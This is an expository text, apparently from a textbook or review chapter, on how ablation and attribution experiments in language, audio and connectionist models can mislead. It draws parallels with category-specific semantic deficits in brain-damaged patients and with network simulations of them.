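Attribution methods estimate how much a model's answer depends on each unit. They compare an input with a slightly altered one that has a different correct answer. For each unit, they multiply the change in its value by the gradient, which is how fast the answer's score changes as the unit's value changes. If a unit's value changes by 3 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is 1.5. This is much faster than ablating every unit in turn, but the results are approximate, and different versions of the method can disagree badly.

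In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two attribution methods to select components in five language models for six tasks, including addition and school science questions. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. The two methods' selections for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while selections by the same method for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method could therefore change the selection more than the choice of task did.

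### Ablated category against tested category

To find out whether an ablation is selective, researchers remove a set of features for each category and test every category after each removal. In this invented example, the numbers are percentage points of accuracy lost:

| Set removed | Loss on animals | Loss on tools |
|---|---|---|
| Animal set | 30 | 10 |
| Tool set | 28 | 12 |
| Random set | 27 | 9 |

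In the first row, the loss on animals is three times the loss on tools. But the loss on animals is about as large whichever set of features we remove, so animals are probably just easier to disrupt, and the first row alone doesn't show a selective failure. Comparing losses within a column avoids this mistake because the test stays the same, but removing one set may simply do more damage overall than removing another. Good evidence for a double dissociation should therefore hold both within rows and within columns.

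Li and Subramani summarise the columns with a specificity gap, which is the loss on a task from removing its own set minus the average loss on that task from removing the other tasks' sets. For animals in the example, this is 30 − 28 = 2 points. Under one attribution method, the average gap was 0.7 points when they zeroed whole components (attention heads or entire feed-forward blocks) and 29.4 points when they zeroed individual neurons.

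The same models therefore look almost completely unselective or strongly selective depending on the size of the parts removed. The component sets for different tasks shared many feed-forward blocks, whereas the neuron sets hardly overlapped, except those for two closely related science tests. However, Li and Subramani built each neuron set from neurons that mattered in at least half of a task's examples. For a typical model and task, these made up only about 4 per cent of the important neurons in any one example, so a set may be specific to a task but leave out most of what the model uses to perform it.

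### How the selection method decides the result

*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) compared methods for selecting neurons in models that take speech as input and answer in text. Each model received a clip and chose the speaker's emotion from a numbered list. Zhao and colleagues recorded how often each neuron was active on clips that the intact model had classified correctly. They then zeroed the highest-ranking 0.5 per cent of neurons for each emotion and tested the model on different clips.

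One method ranked neurons by how often they were active for an emotion. Another, which they call mean activation difference, ranked them by how far that frequency was from the neuron's average across all emotions. These two invented neurons show how differently the methods work when there are five emotions:

| Neuron | Active for anger | Active for each other emotion | Frequency score for anger | Difference score for anger |
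|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 94% | 95 | 0.8 |
| Second | 40% | 10% | 40 | 24 |

The frequency method would choose the first neuron, which is almost as active for every other emotion as for anger. The difference method would choose the second. Because the difference method ignores the sign of the difference, it can also choose a neuron that is unusually inactive for anger.

IEMOCAP is a collection of recorded dialogues labelled by emotion. With it, Zhao and colleagues got these changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for a model called Qwen2.5-Omni-7B:

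| How they chose the neurons | Same emotion | Other emotions, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | −9.00 | −8.97 |
| Mean activation difference | −12.90 | −0.12 |
| Lead over the second-highest emotion | −13.50 | +1.43 |
| Concentration in few emotions | −0.30 | +0.25 |

Ablating random neurons changed accuracy by −0.32 points. A researcher who used only the frequency method would conclude that the model has no emotion-specific neurons, or, if they tested only the matching emotion, might mistake the nine-point loss for evidence of "anger neurons". The difference method indicated that the same model does have emotion-specific neurons. It gave a similar result for another model, Kimi-Audio, where accuracy fell by 16.00 points on the matching emotion and 2.60 on the others. The concentration score found almost nothing, even though it also compares emotions. It doesn't account for how active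 a neuron is overall, so a neuron that is almost never active can rank highly.

The intact Qwen model was right on about 48 per cent of the IEMOCAP clips, and guessing among five emotions would give 20 per cent, so a loss of 12.90 points is nearly half of its advantage over guessing. This loss doesn't prove that the model could no longer recognise the emotion. If an ablation only made the model less likely to answer "anger", accuracy on angry clips would fall, and accuracy on other clips might rise slightly because the model would mistake fewer of them for angry ones. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the numbering of the options, which rules out a preference for a particular number but not a bias against a particular emotion. To distinguish such a bias from a failure to recognise anger, we would need to know how often the model wrongly answered "anger" before and after the ablation.

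### Controls

Removing any large set of neurons may cause some damage, so researchers compare the chosen set with random sets of the same size. Zhao and colleagues averaged over five random sets. Li and Subramani also matched the types of component, because a feed-forward block does much more than a single attention head. They subtracted the accuracy after targeted ablation from the accuracy after random ablation, then divided by the intact accuracy. If accuracy is 80 per cent intact, 72 per cent after random ablation and 40 per cent after targeted ablation, the result is (72 − 40)/80 = 0.4.

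Comparing the chosen neurons with an equal number of random ones is unfair if the chosen neurons are much more active. In the Qwen model, removing the frequently active neurons reduced performance on every emotion, while removing random ones had almost no effect. Removing a set can therefore do more harm than removing a random set even if the chosen neurons represent nothing about the category. A stricter control would use random neurons with a similar level of activity.

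Measured selectivity also depends on the size of the ablation. As Zhao and colleagues zeroed more neurons, the loss on the matching emotion grew, but so did the losses on others. An ablation that is too small may have no detectable effect, while one that is too large may make every category fail. Instead of choosing one arbitrary size, researchers can remove progressively larger sets and plot accuracy at each step. Morcos and colleagues did this with several random orders of removal, since a single order might happen to remove an important unit early.

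Categories should also be equally difficult, and equal accuracy before the ablation does not ensure this. Suppose the intact network scores the correct answer 1 point above its nearest rival for every animal and 5 points above for every tool, so it gets everything right. If an ablation takes 2 points off every lead, the network gets every animal wrong and every tool right, although the damage to both was the same. Matching the categories on the size of the lead before the ablation would prevent this false sign of selectivity.

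Ablations of the same nominal size can damage a model by very different amounts, so it helps to compare ablations that cause the same overall loss. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, ranked a model's weights by multiplying each one by its gradient. They zeroed the top 1 per cent of the weights that mattered across languages and, in separate tests, the top 1 per cent of those that mattered mainly for one language. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the shared weights raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, while removing weights specific to one language left the model broadly working.

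To match the damage, a researcher can increase the strength of each ablation until the average drop in score is the same. Suppose ablating either an animal set or a tool set lowers scores by 10 points on average. If ablating the animal set lowers scores by 18 points on animals and 2 on tools, and ablating the tool set lowers them by 3 on animals and 17 on tools, differences in difficulty or ablation strength would not easily explain the result. The researcher should also choose the sets on one group of examples and measure the drops on another. Otherwise the sets may fit peculiarities of the examples used to choose them.

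### Abnormal values, self-repair and duplicates

Even with these controls, the replacement value can create a selective failure. The unit in the earlier example has the value 6 for animals and 4 for tools. If the next layer subtracts 5 and treats a positive result as evidence for an animal and a negative one as evidence for a tool, setting the unit to zero gives −5. This is strong evidence for a tool whatever the picture shows, so the network fails on animals and still recognises tools. Setting the unit to 10 gives +5 and produces the opposite failure. Together, the two replacements produce a double dissociation, although the unit is equally useful for recognising animals and tools. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that setting a unit to zero can send a strong signal in this way if zero is an unusual value for it. Setting this unit to its mean of 5 would give no evidence for either category.

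Zero ablation can also hide a dependence. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, chose neurons in the language model Mistral Nemo that appeared specific to Vietnamese, then tested it on questions in Vietnamese. These are its scores for exactly correct answers, with neurons chosen by two different methods:

| How they chose the neurons | Intact | Set to zero | Set to their mean | Set to their 10th percentile |
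|---|---|---|---|---|
| High activity relative to the neuron's usual range | 39 | 39 | 11 | 0 |
| Activity concentrated in few languages | 39 | 13 | 42 | 11 |

Zero ablation alone would suggest that the neurons in the first set are irrelevant, yet fixing them at other values ruins performance. Mondal and colleagues conclude that setting a neuron to zero does not reliably switch it off. The 10th percentile may not be any better, since holding many neurons at low values together may also be abnormal. Neurons may still matter even if zero ablation causes no loss. A selective loss from zero ablation is more convincing when another replacement value also produces it. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

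Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, an effect called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters by giving it 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the model's preferred answer, then ablated one layer and measured how later layers' contributions changed. After some ablations, a later attention layer contributed more. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally reduce the score of the preferred answer, also reduced it less. In the middle of the network, where these effects were strongest, they restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

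If an ablated layer had contributed 10 points to the correct answer, for example, changes in later layers might restore 7, so the final score would fall by only 3. The intact network may therefore rely on a layer even if removing it causes little or no loss. Compensation can also distort selectivity. If later layers can compensate for the loss on tools but not on animals, the ablation will impair performance only on animals, even if the removed layer contributed equally to both. Researchers can check for this by measuring how later layers' contributions change and by ablating the compensating layers too. McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers in one model, so their 70 per cent figure may not apply to smaller features or other networks.

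A network may also carry the same information in several directions at once. If three features each suffice to identify an animal, removing any one causes no loss, so testing them one at a time would suggest that all three are irrelevant. Removing all three would make recognition fail. Morcos and colleagues describe how dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, can encourage such copies. They trained networks with dropout on images with random labels, which the networks could learn only by memorising them. Accuracy barely fell until the fraction of ablated units exceeded the fraction that dropout had switched off during training. Beyond that point, these networks were much more sensitive to further ablation than networks trained on the correct labels.

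An ablation that doesn't impair performance is weak evidence that the network doesn't need the feature, unless the ablation also removes likely duplicates. Unequal duplication can also make an impairment look selective. If a network has three copies of a feature for animals and only one for tools, removing one copy of each will impair its performance on tools but not on animals, even though it depends on both features.

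## How losing one type of feature impairs one category

Farah and McClelland (1991) tested the sensory/functional theory by building it into a small network and then damaging it, as described in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*. The units that stored meaning differed only in the type of knowledge they represented, with some representing how a thing looks and others what it does or is for. The network had no units reserved for living or nonliving things.

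### Counting descriptions in a dictionary

To check the theory's assumption that we know living things mainly by appearance and nonliving things mainly by use, Farah and McClelland gave 42 students dictionary definitions of the living and nonliving things that Warrington and Shallice had used with their patients. Half the students underlined words describing an item's appearance, and the other half underlined words describing what it does or is for. These are the averages per definition:

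| | Visual descriptions | Functional descriptions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | 2.68 | 0.35 | 7.7 to 1 |
| Nonliving things | 1.57 | 1.11 | 1.4 to 1 |

Only half of the assumption held. The definitions of living things contained mostly visual descriptions, but those of nonliving things also contained more visual than functional descriptions. If the theory is right, the larger share of visual descriptions for living things must be enough to produce both kinds of patient.

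### The network

The network had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 "semantic" units for meaning. Of the semantic units, 60 were visual and 20 functional, because the students had underlined about three times as many visual as functional descriptions overall. The picture units received input from a picture, while the visual semantic units held knowledge of how something looks, which a name could also activate. Connections ran in both directions within and between these groups, but none linked names directly to pictures, so the network had to go through the semantic units to name a picture.

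Farah and McClelland trained the network on ten living and ten nonliving things. Each was a random pattern of +1s and −1s across all the name and picture units and some of the semantic units. Living things used an average of 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and nonliving things used 9.4 and 6.7, which matches the students' ratios. Because the values were random, living things did not particularly resemble each other.

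When the network receives a picture, activation spreads from the picture units to the semantic units and on to the name units. In each of ten cycles, every unit adds up what it receives from the others, weighted by the strength of the connections, and adjusts its value. In training, the researchers compared these values with the correct ones and changed the weights to reduce the errors. They went through every name and picture 100 times, and after each round they shrank all the weights by 2 per cent, which makes a network less likely to rely on a few strong connections.

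They then removed units from either the visual or the functional group, giving each unit in that group the same chance of removal. They did this five times at each level of damage, starting from the intact network each time. The damaged network had to produce names for pictures and pictures for names. An answer counted as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other 19, so guessing would score 5 per cent.

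### How much of each item a loss removes

The average numbers of units are enough to work out how much of each item's semantic pattern a given loss removes. An average living thing has 16.1 + 2.1 = 18.2 semantic units. Removing 80 per cent of the visual units takes away 0.8 × 16.1 = 12.9 of them, or 71 per cent of the pattern. An average nonliving thing has 9.4 + 6.7 = 16.1 semantic units and loses 0.8 × 9.4 = 7.5, or 47 per cent. The same calculation for other levels of damage can be set beside the network's scores:

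| Units removed | Living pattern lost | Living things correct | Nonliving pattern lost | Nonliving things correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of visual | 18% | 98% | 12% | 97% |
| 40% of visual | 35% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| 60% of visual | 53% | 70% | 35% | 88% |
| 80% of visual | 71% | 22% | 47% | 80% |
| 99% of visual | 88% | 5% | 58% | 73% |
| 40% of functional | 5% | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| 80% of functional | 9% | 100% | 33% | 87% |
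| 99% of functional | 11% | 100% | 41% | 73% |

The scores depend mostly on how much of the pattern is missing, and an item's category makes almost no difference when the losses are similar. Among items that had lost 35 per cent of their pattern, living things scored 86 per cent and nonliving things scored 88 per cent. Living things that had lost 53 per cent scored 70 per cent, and nonliving things that had lost 58 per cent scored 73 per cent. The damage looks selective because removing the same units removes more of the pattern for one category than for the other.

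The impairment also becomes more selective as damage increases, because performance drops sharply once more than about half of a pattern is lost. Accuracy on living things fell from 70 to 22 per cent as the share of their pattern that was lost rose from 53 to 71 per cent. Removing every visual unit would destroy only 58 per cent of the pattern for nonliving things, because the other 42 per cent is functional.

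Damage to the two groups of units therefore produces a double dissociation, but the damage is less selective than it appears from the naming scores. Farah and McClelland also compared the full semantic pattern after damage with the correct pattern, using a dot product scaled so that the intact network scores 1. With 99 per cent of the functional units removed, the score fell to 0.36 for nonliving things and 0.40 for living things. The network still named every living thing correctly, although its representations of living things had deteriorated almost as much as those of nonliving things. Removing the visual units produced a larger difference, with scores of 0.32 for living things and 0.42 for nonliving things.

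Farah and McClelland found the same broad pattern of results when they trained the network for half as long, trained it for twice as long, left out the shrinking of the weights, or used equal numbers of visual and functional units. The network trained without weight shrinking was much more fragile, however.

### Why functional knowledge suffers too

Like K.C. and E.W., a patient of Silveri and Gainotti did badly on nonvisual facts about animals. Farah and McClelland note that this patient could identify only 58 per cent of animals from nonvisual descriptions such as "king of the jungle", which healthy people had rated as easy.

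To see whether the network would behave in the same way, they removed only visual units and measured the match in the functional units, all of which were still there:

| Visual units removed | Functional match, living things | Functional match, nonliving things |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The functional units were intact but could no longer settle into the right pattern, because each unit gets part of its input from the other semantic units. During training, the units that represent an item develop connections through which they push each other towards their correct values. If many of these units are removed, the rest lose that support.

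A rough calculation shows why losing visual units impairs knowledge of living things more than knowledge of nonliving things. Suppose every unit in an item's semantic pattern gives equal support to every other. In a living thing, a functional unit gets support from an average of 16.1 visual units and 1.1 other functional units, or 17.2 in all. Removing 80 per cent of the visual units leaves 3.2 + 1.1 = 4.3, a quarter of the original support. In a nonliving thing, support falls from 9.4 + 5.7 = 15.1 to 1.9 + 5.7 = 7.6, half of the original. The drops in the simulation were smaller, partly because the functional units still received input directly from the picture or name.

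Damage to only one type of knowledge could therefore impair every type of knowledge about animals. For the same reason, an ablation experiment can stop a feature from working properly without removing it.

### A deficit for spoken names only

McCarthy and Warrington described a man who could identify 94 per cent of living things from pictures but only 33 per cent from their spoken names. For nonliving things, he scored 98 per cent from pictures and 89 per cent from names. When he saw a picture of a rhinoceros, he said that it was enormous, weighed over a ton and lived in Africa. When he heard the word, he could say only that it was an animal. McCarthy and Warrington suggested that the brain might have a separate store of knowledge for each combination of category and input modality, such as living things that we see or living things that we hear named.

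Farah and McClelland reproduced the pattern with no such stores. They left every unit in place and cut connections running from the name units to the visual semantic units:

| Connections cut | Living things, from names | Nonliving things, from names | Either, from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| 60% | 56% | 76% | 100% |
| 80% | 30% | 66% | 100% |
| All | 0% | 80% | 100% |

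Pictures still activated the visual semantic units, so the network continued to name them perfectly. The name of a nonliving thing could activate its functional units, which then helped to activate the visual ones. A living thing has few functional units, so its name could hardly activate the visual units this way. Oddly, the network did better on nonliving things with all the connections cut than with 80 per cent cut. Farah and McClelland attribute this to noise, since the few surviving connections activated the wrong visual units and interfered with the help from the functional ones.

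The patient tended to fail on the same items each time. Shallice had proposed that this consistency is a sign of damage to knowledge itself, not just to access to it. But cutting connections in the network also made it fail consistently on particular items, because some connections matter more for one item than for another.

Work on optic aphasia supports the idea that poor access to one store of knowledge can look like evidence for two. *Deficits in lexical and semantic processing* (Shelton and Caramazza, 1999) describes D.H.Y., who could name only 2 of 47 objects by sight but 44 of 47 by touch. She did well on simple tests of understanding what she saw, and researchers had taken results like this as evidence for separate visual and verbal stores. On tests that required more detailed knowledge, however, she scored only 50 to 88 per cent with pictures and performed normally without them.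 Too little information seems to have passed from the pictures to her knowledge, and if so, a single store can explain her case. Likewise, if a network that takes images and text fails with only one of them, that is weak evidence that each has its own features.

### Do living things really depend more on visual features?

Caramazza and Shelton (1998), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain*, object that the dictionary experiment was biased. Farah and McClelland had asked students to look for what an item "does or what it is for", which suits a hammer better than a lion. Students would not have underlined the fact that lions live in Africa, for example, because it is neither visual nor functional in this sense.

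Gainotti (2012), in *The Role of Body-Related and Environmental Sources of Knowledge in the Construction*, reports that the difference between living and nonliving things was no longer significant when Caramazza and Shelton compared sensory descriptions with all other descriptions. Garrard, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2001), in *Prototypicality, Distinctiveness, and Intercorrelation*, also doubt that dictionary definitions reflect how concepts are made up in people's memory. Instead, they asked 20 volunteers to complete phrases such as "an owl is", "an owl has" and "an owl can" for 64 items. Gainotti counts this among several later studies whose results were still inconsistent.

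The objection matters because the effect depends on visual units making up a larger share of a living thing's pattern than of a nonliving thing's. Suppose each living thing in the network had nine more units for facts such as where it lives, and nonliving things had none. Visual units would then make up 16.1 of 27.2, or 59 per cent, of a living thing's pattern, compared with 58 per cent for a nonliving thing. Removing visual units would take about the same share from both, and most of the selective failure should disappear. Farah and McClelland acknowledged that adding other types of knowledge could change their results if those types were distributed in the opposite way. Their version with equal numbers of visual and functional units doesn't answer the objection, because it kept the students' ratios between the categories, so visual units still made up 73 per cent of a living thing's pattern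 and 33 per cent of a nonliving thing's.

Gainotti replies that studies give more consistent results when they use the finer types of knowledge in his modified theory. This theory still holds that categories rely unequally on different types of feature, but it changes which loss should impair only one category. Since people rate vision as the main source of knowledge for both living things and artefacts, losing visual features alone may impair both, and a deficit limited to living things would require losing other sensory features as well.

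### Deficits narrower than "living things"

The network cannot explain the patients who lost only fruit and vegetables, because all ten of its living things depend on much the same mix of units. Hart and Gordon, in *Neural subsystems for object knowledge*, describe the opposite problem in K.R., who could not name animals from pictures or sounds but had no such difficulty with other things. Garrard and colleagues cite a case from Hillis and Caramazza that is even harder to explain, a patient who knew about animals but had trouble with fruit, vegetables and inanimate objects.

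The usual reply is to add more types of feature. If taste and smell made up 40 per cent of the pattern for a fruit and 5 per cent of the pattern for an animal, losing them would impair fruit and largely spare animals. If fruit and tools both relied on features for handling, losing those could produce an impairment like that of Hillis and Caramazza's patient. The same mechanism would work in each case, but these percentages are invented. To explain a real patient this way, researchers would need to measure how much each category relies on each type of feature in healthy people, rather than choose the ratios to fit the patient.

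Some deficits also fit poorly with a division between living and nonliving things. Farah and McClelland mention a patient who had lost knowledge of most nonliving things but still knew about bridges and windmills, perhaps because people know large outdoor objects mainly by sight. Evidence against the sensory/functional theory does not necessarily support grouping by category. Laiacona and colleagues concluded that their patient's results were consistent with domain-specific systems, but also with theories based on correlations among an object's properties.

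### Patients whose visual and functional knowledge are equally poor

In the network, losing visual units always harms visual knowledge of living things more than functional knowledge of them. Many of the patients known in 1991 seemed to show the same difference. But Caramazza and Shelton objected that several of the studies of these patients had not checked whether the visual and functional questions were equally hard. Garrard and colleagues cite better-controlled studies in which patients had equal difficulty with both.

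Lost support among units explains why functional knowledge of living things suffers, but not why it should suffer as much as visual knowledge. With 99 per cent of the visual units removed, the functional match for living things was 0.65, while the match for their whole pattern was 0.32. Removing functional units as well would narrow this gap, but it would also impair knowledge of nonliving things. If 80 per cent of both groups were removed, every item would lose 80 per cent of its pattern, and there would be no reason to expect knowledge of nonliving things to survive.

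A patient's answers may not show differences in the underlying activation. Suppose a patient can answer a question only if the relevant match, measured as a dot product, is above 0.75. When the model loses 80 per cent of its visual units, the functional match is 0.70 for living things and 0.84 for nonliving ones. The patient would then fail both visual and functional questions about animals but could still answer functional questions about tools. Farah and McClelland caution that their dot products are quite removed from the questions patients answer, so the threshold is only a possibility. Testing it would require easier and harder questions of each type, to reveal any knowledge that was weakened but not lost.

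Garrard and colleagues discuss two patients with other mismatches between the type of knowledge lost and the category impaired. I.W. had selectively lost visual knowledge but still had relatively good knowledge of living things. The network can produce this pattern only if the damage is mild. With 20 per cent of its visual units removed, it scored 98 per cent on living things and 97 per cent on nonliving things. S.E. had a large deficit for living things, but his associative knowledge was poor rather than his visual knowledge. No amount of damage to the visual units can explain that pattern.

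### What the network proves

Farah and McClelland built the division between visual and functional features into their network and decided how many units of each type every item would have, so the simulations do not prove that the brain, or any trained network, sorts its features this way. McClelland later worked with Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues on a network whose semantic representations emerge as it learns. The 1991 network was also not meant to explain the selective loss of face recognition, which Farah and McClelland attribute to the visual system that supplies the input.

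The network does prove that a category deficit can occur without any grouping of features by category. Its average visual unit is part of the representations of 27 per cent of the living things and 16 per cent of the nonliving ones. For functional units, the figures are about 10 and 34 per cent. Someone who looked for units more involved in living things, without knowing how the network was built, would mostly find visual units and might call them "living-thing units". Ablating 80 per cent of them would seem to confirm the label, since the network would then recognise 22 per cent of living things and 80 per cent of nonliving ones. To discover the mistake, the experimenter would have to test a nonliving thing represented like an animal, with about 16 visual units and 2 functional ones. The network should fail on it about as often as it fails on animals.

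## How category deficits arise without separate stores

Farah and McClelland's network loses its knowledge of living things only when the damage falls mainly on its visual units. A virus or a stroke might cause such localised damage, but Alzheimer's damages the brain widely, and some Alzheimer's patients still lose one category more than another. French and Mareschal (1998) argue in *Could Category-Specific Semantic deficits Reflect Differences in the Distributions of Features* that if living and nonliving things differed only in their mix of visual and functional features, widespread damage should impair both equally.

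Other researchers have produced category deficits by damaging a network at random, or by damaging a part that every concept uses. They explain these deficits by how the features of a category occur together, how similar its members are, and which parts of the network are connected.

### Features that support one another

Devlin, Gonnerman and colleagues (1998), in *Category-specific semantic deficits in focal and widespread brain damage*, built a network that groups features by type but not by category. Both local and widespread damage to the network can impair one category more than the other. They attribute this mainly to categories differing in which of their features occur together. In animals, for example, having eyes occurs with being able to see. McRae, Seidenberg and de Sa (1997), in *On the Nature and Scope of Featural Representations of Word Meaning*, also found that features correlate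 differently in living things and artefacts.

As in Farah and McClelland's network, features that occur together come to support one another during training. If damage weakens one, the rest can restore it, but if too many fail, the remaining ones may fail too. Features that occur independently can't restore one another, but losing some of them doesn't make the others fail.

A simplified example shows how this can change which category suffers. Suppose damage cuts off each feature's input with a certain probability. An independent feature survives if it keeps its own input. Correlated features come in groups of five, and all five survive if at least three keep their input. Otherwise, the whole group fails.

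| Chance of losing input | Independent features that survive | Correlated features that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 94% |
| 40% | 60% | 68% |
| 60% | 40% | 32% |
| 80% | 20% | 6% |

If living things rely mostly on correlated features, mild damage will impair artefacts more and severe damage will impair living things more, which is the order Devlin and colleagues predicted. Gonnerman, Andersen and colleagues (1997) attribute opposite deficits in Alzheimer's patients to different stages of the disease. A double dissociation could therefore come from different amounts of the same damage. Ablating 20 per cent of a network's features might also produce the opposite deficit from ablating 60 per cent.

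Tyler, Moss and their collaborators predict the reverse order. They too think that correlated features resist damage, but they disagree about which features are correlated. In *The distinctiveness of form and function in category structure*, Durrant-Peatfield, Tyler and colleagues (1997) note that a saw's serrated edge goes with sawing, but a tiger's stripes don't go with any particular thing tigers do. The features that animals share, such as eyes and legs, do go with functions such as seeing and walking. Mild damage should therefore remove the stripes but spare the serrated edge, so a patient knows a tiger is an animal but not which one.

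To test this, they wrote feature patterns for eight artefacts and eight living things, grouped in categories of four. Each artefact had one distinctive perceptual feature, one function that always accompanied it, and two perceptual features shared with its category. Each living thing had one distinctive perceptual feature with no matching function, plus two perceptual and two functional features shared with its category. They trained 300 networks to reproduce these patterns, then set 10 to 80 per cent of the connections to zero.

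The distinctive features of artefacts withstood damage better than those of living things until about 60 per cent of the connections were gone, after which there was no significant difference. The shared features of living things withstood damage better than the shared perceptual features of artefacts at every level of damage. Telling a tiger from a lion requires distinctive features, so mild damage should impair the identification of living things more than that of artefacts. Once damage has removed the distinctive features of both categories, living things should have the advantage because their shared features survive better.

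The functional features of living things were more accurate than those of artefacts after mild damage, as expected from this account, but unexpectedly less accurate after severe damage. The severely damaged networks tended to activate every feature a little, and common features most. Shared functions such as walking were common, so the networks activated them even for items without those functions.

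Durrant-Peatfield and colleagues have some support for their patterns. People they asked to list the properties of things gave three times as many distinctive functions for artefacts as for living things, but similar numbers of distinctive perceptual features for both. Still, the saw's edge has an advantage over the tiger's stripes because the researchers built a correlation into one category and left it out of the other. Evidence from patients has not settled which category fails first, although Devlin and colleagues reported that their predictions agreed with the data then available. The networks show that correlations can reverse a deficit, but not which category should fail first in people or in a network trained on other data.

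### Crowding in a shared hub

Semantic dementia is a progressive disease that erodes the front of both temporal lobes and, with them, knowledge of what words and objects mean. Herpes encephalitis damages much the same area. Yet nearly half of the published patients with worse knowledge of living things had herpes encephalitis, while only one of 30 carefully tested patients with semantic dementia showed that pattern. Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers (2007), in *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things*, compared seven patients with each disease. The groups did about equally well at pointing to the picture that matched a spoken name:

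| Test | Herpes encephalitis | Semantic dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Matching names to pictures | 90% | 86% |
| Naming animals | 72% | 48% |
| Naming artefacts | 93% | 44% |
| Giving specific names for animals, such as "kingfisher" | 28% | 26% |
| Giving specific names for artefacts, such as "Rolls Royce" | 34% | 27% |

Lambon Ralph and colleagues asked whether two kinds of damage to the same place could produce these results. Their network has a visual layer, a verbal layer for names and facts, and a hub between them. Every type of information passes through the hub, and every hub unit helps to represent every concept, so no hub unit is dedicated to animals or to purely visual knowledge.

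The network's training set contained 30 living things and 30 artefacts, with each group divided into six categories of five. Items in the same category, such as two birds or two cars, were alike in both groups. But different categories of living things, such as birds and fish, had much more in common than different categories of artefacts, such as cars and boats. The network learned to produce all the information about an item from its picture, its name or a description.

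To simulate semantic dementia, they removed randomly chosen connections into, out of and within the hub. The network then named living things and artefacts equally badly. To simulate herpes encephalitis, they kept every connection but raised or lowered its weight by a random amount. The network then named living things worse than artefacts, by about the same margin as the patients. They compared the two kinds of damage at levels where the network matched names to pictures as accurately as the patients did, so a difference in overall severity does not explain the result.

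The random changes distort the pattern in the hub without weakening it. Suppose the patterns for a bird and a fish are 2 units apart, those for a car and a boat are 6 apart, and the network gives the name of the nearest original pattern. If damage moves each pattern 1.5 units towards its neighbour, the network calls the bird a fish but still names the car correctly. The same amount of damage causes errors only for the animals because their patterns are closer together.

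Lambon Ralph and colleagues argue that removing connections also weakens the signal, which they call dimming. A weak signal from a picture of a bird can still bring the hub into the region for animals, because animals have so much in common, but it may settle on the wrong animal. A weak signal from a car may not come close enough to any familiar pattern to produce a name. The network makes about the same number of mistakes in both categories, but for different reasons.

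Lambon Ralph and colleagues tested this explanation's predictions on the patients. If herpes encephalitis distorts patterns without weakening them, patients with it should more often give the name of something similar, such as "dog" for a fox. Patients with semantic dementia should more often give no name, or only a broad one such as "animal". Both groups made the predicted errors, even when the researchers compared subgroups with similar overall accuracy.

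The explanation also implies that the category effect should shrink when the artefacts resemble one another as closely as the animals do. Makes of car are about as alike as breeds of dog, and when the herpes patients had to give specific names, they were no longer significantly worse at animals. Their scores were low, but still high enough for a difference to be detectable. Lambon Ralph and colleagues conclude that these patients had difficulty telling similar things apart rather than a category-specific impairment. Likewise, an ablation that appears to remove "animals" from a network may have made it worse at fine distinctions of every kind. Testing the network on closely related artefacts would show whether it had.

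### How far the result depends on the items

Guest and colleagues trained the same type of network on two other sets of 48 items. One came with a public version of the model, and they generated the other from a template that Rogers and colleagues had published with the original model. In both, animals resembled each other more than artefacts did. After training 20 networks on each set, they damaged them in several ways:

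| Damage | Worse category, public set | Worse category, template set |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to weights | Animals | Animals, by less |
| Removing connections | Neither | Artefacts |
| Removing hub units | Animals, slightly | Artefacts, slightly |
| Shrinking all weights | Animals, slightly | Artefacts, slightly |

Random changes to the weights impaired animals more than artefacts with either set, as crowding would predict. Removing connections did not reliably impair the two equally. Guest and colleagues traced this to the number of features per item. Animals had about 42 features each in the public set and 36 in the template set, while artefacts had similar numbers in both. When they raised the number for animals in the template set, the original result returned. Guest and colleagues conclude that more features and more similar neighbours have opposite effects on an item's resistance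 to the removal of connections. The equal impairment that Lambon Ralph and colleagues found with their own 60 items may reflect a balance between these effects.

They also doubt that removing connections dims a pattern. About half of the weights were negative, so cutting connections at random removed about as much inhibition as excitation. Shrinking every weight seems closer to dimming, but which category it impaired more depended on the training set.

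There is better evidence that crowding differs between real categories. Sartori and Lombardi, in *Semantic Relevance and Semantic Disorders*, collected people's descriptions of 254 things and weighted each feature by how well it identifies a concept. A trunk counts for more than four legs in identifying an elephant, for example. They then calculated the average similarity between members of each category, on a scale where 0 means that two things have no features in common:

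| Category | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 0.21 |
| Vegetables | 0.11 |
| Animals | 0.096 |
| Other objects | 0.033 |

Crowding could therefore explain why some patients, such as J.B.R., lose knowledge of musical instruments along with living things, whether or not we know instruments mainly through the senses. Sartori and Lombardi also tested Michelangelo, a patient with a severe deficit for living things after herpes encephalitis. He heard three features of each item and tried to name it. When the features identified living and nonliving things equally well, his deficit almost disappeared. He named 12 of 30 living things and 14 of 30 nonliving things in one test, and 6 of 20 living things and 8 of 20 nonliving things in another. With so few items, the tests could have missed a moderate difference, and Sartori and Lombardi acknowledge that failing to find a difference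 is weak evidence that there is none.

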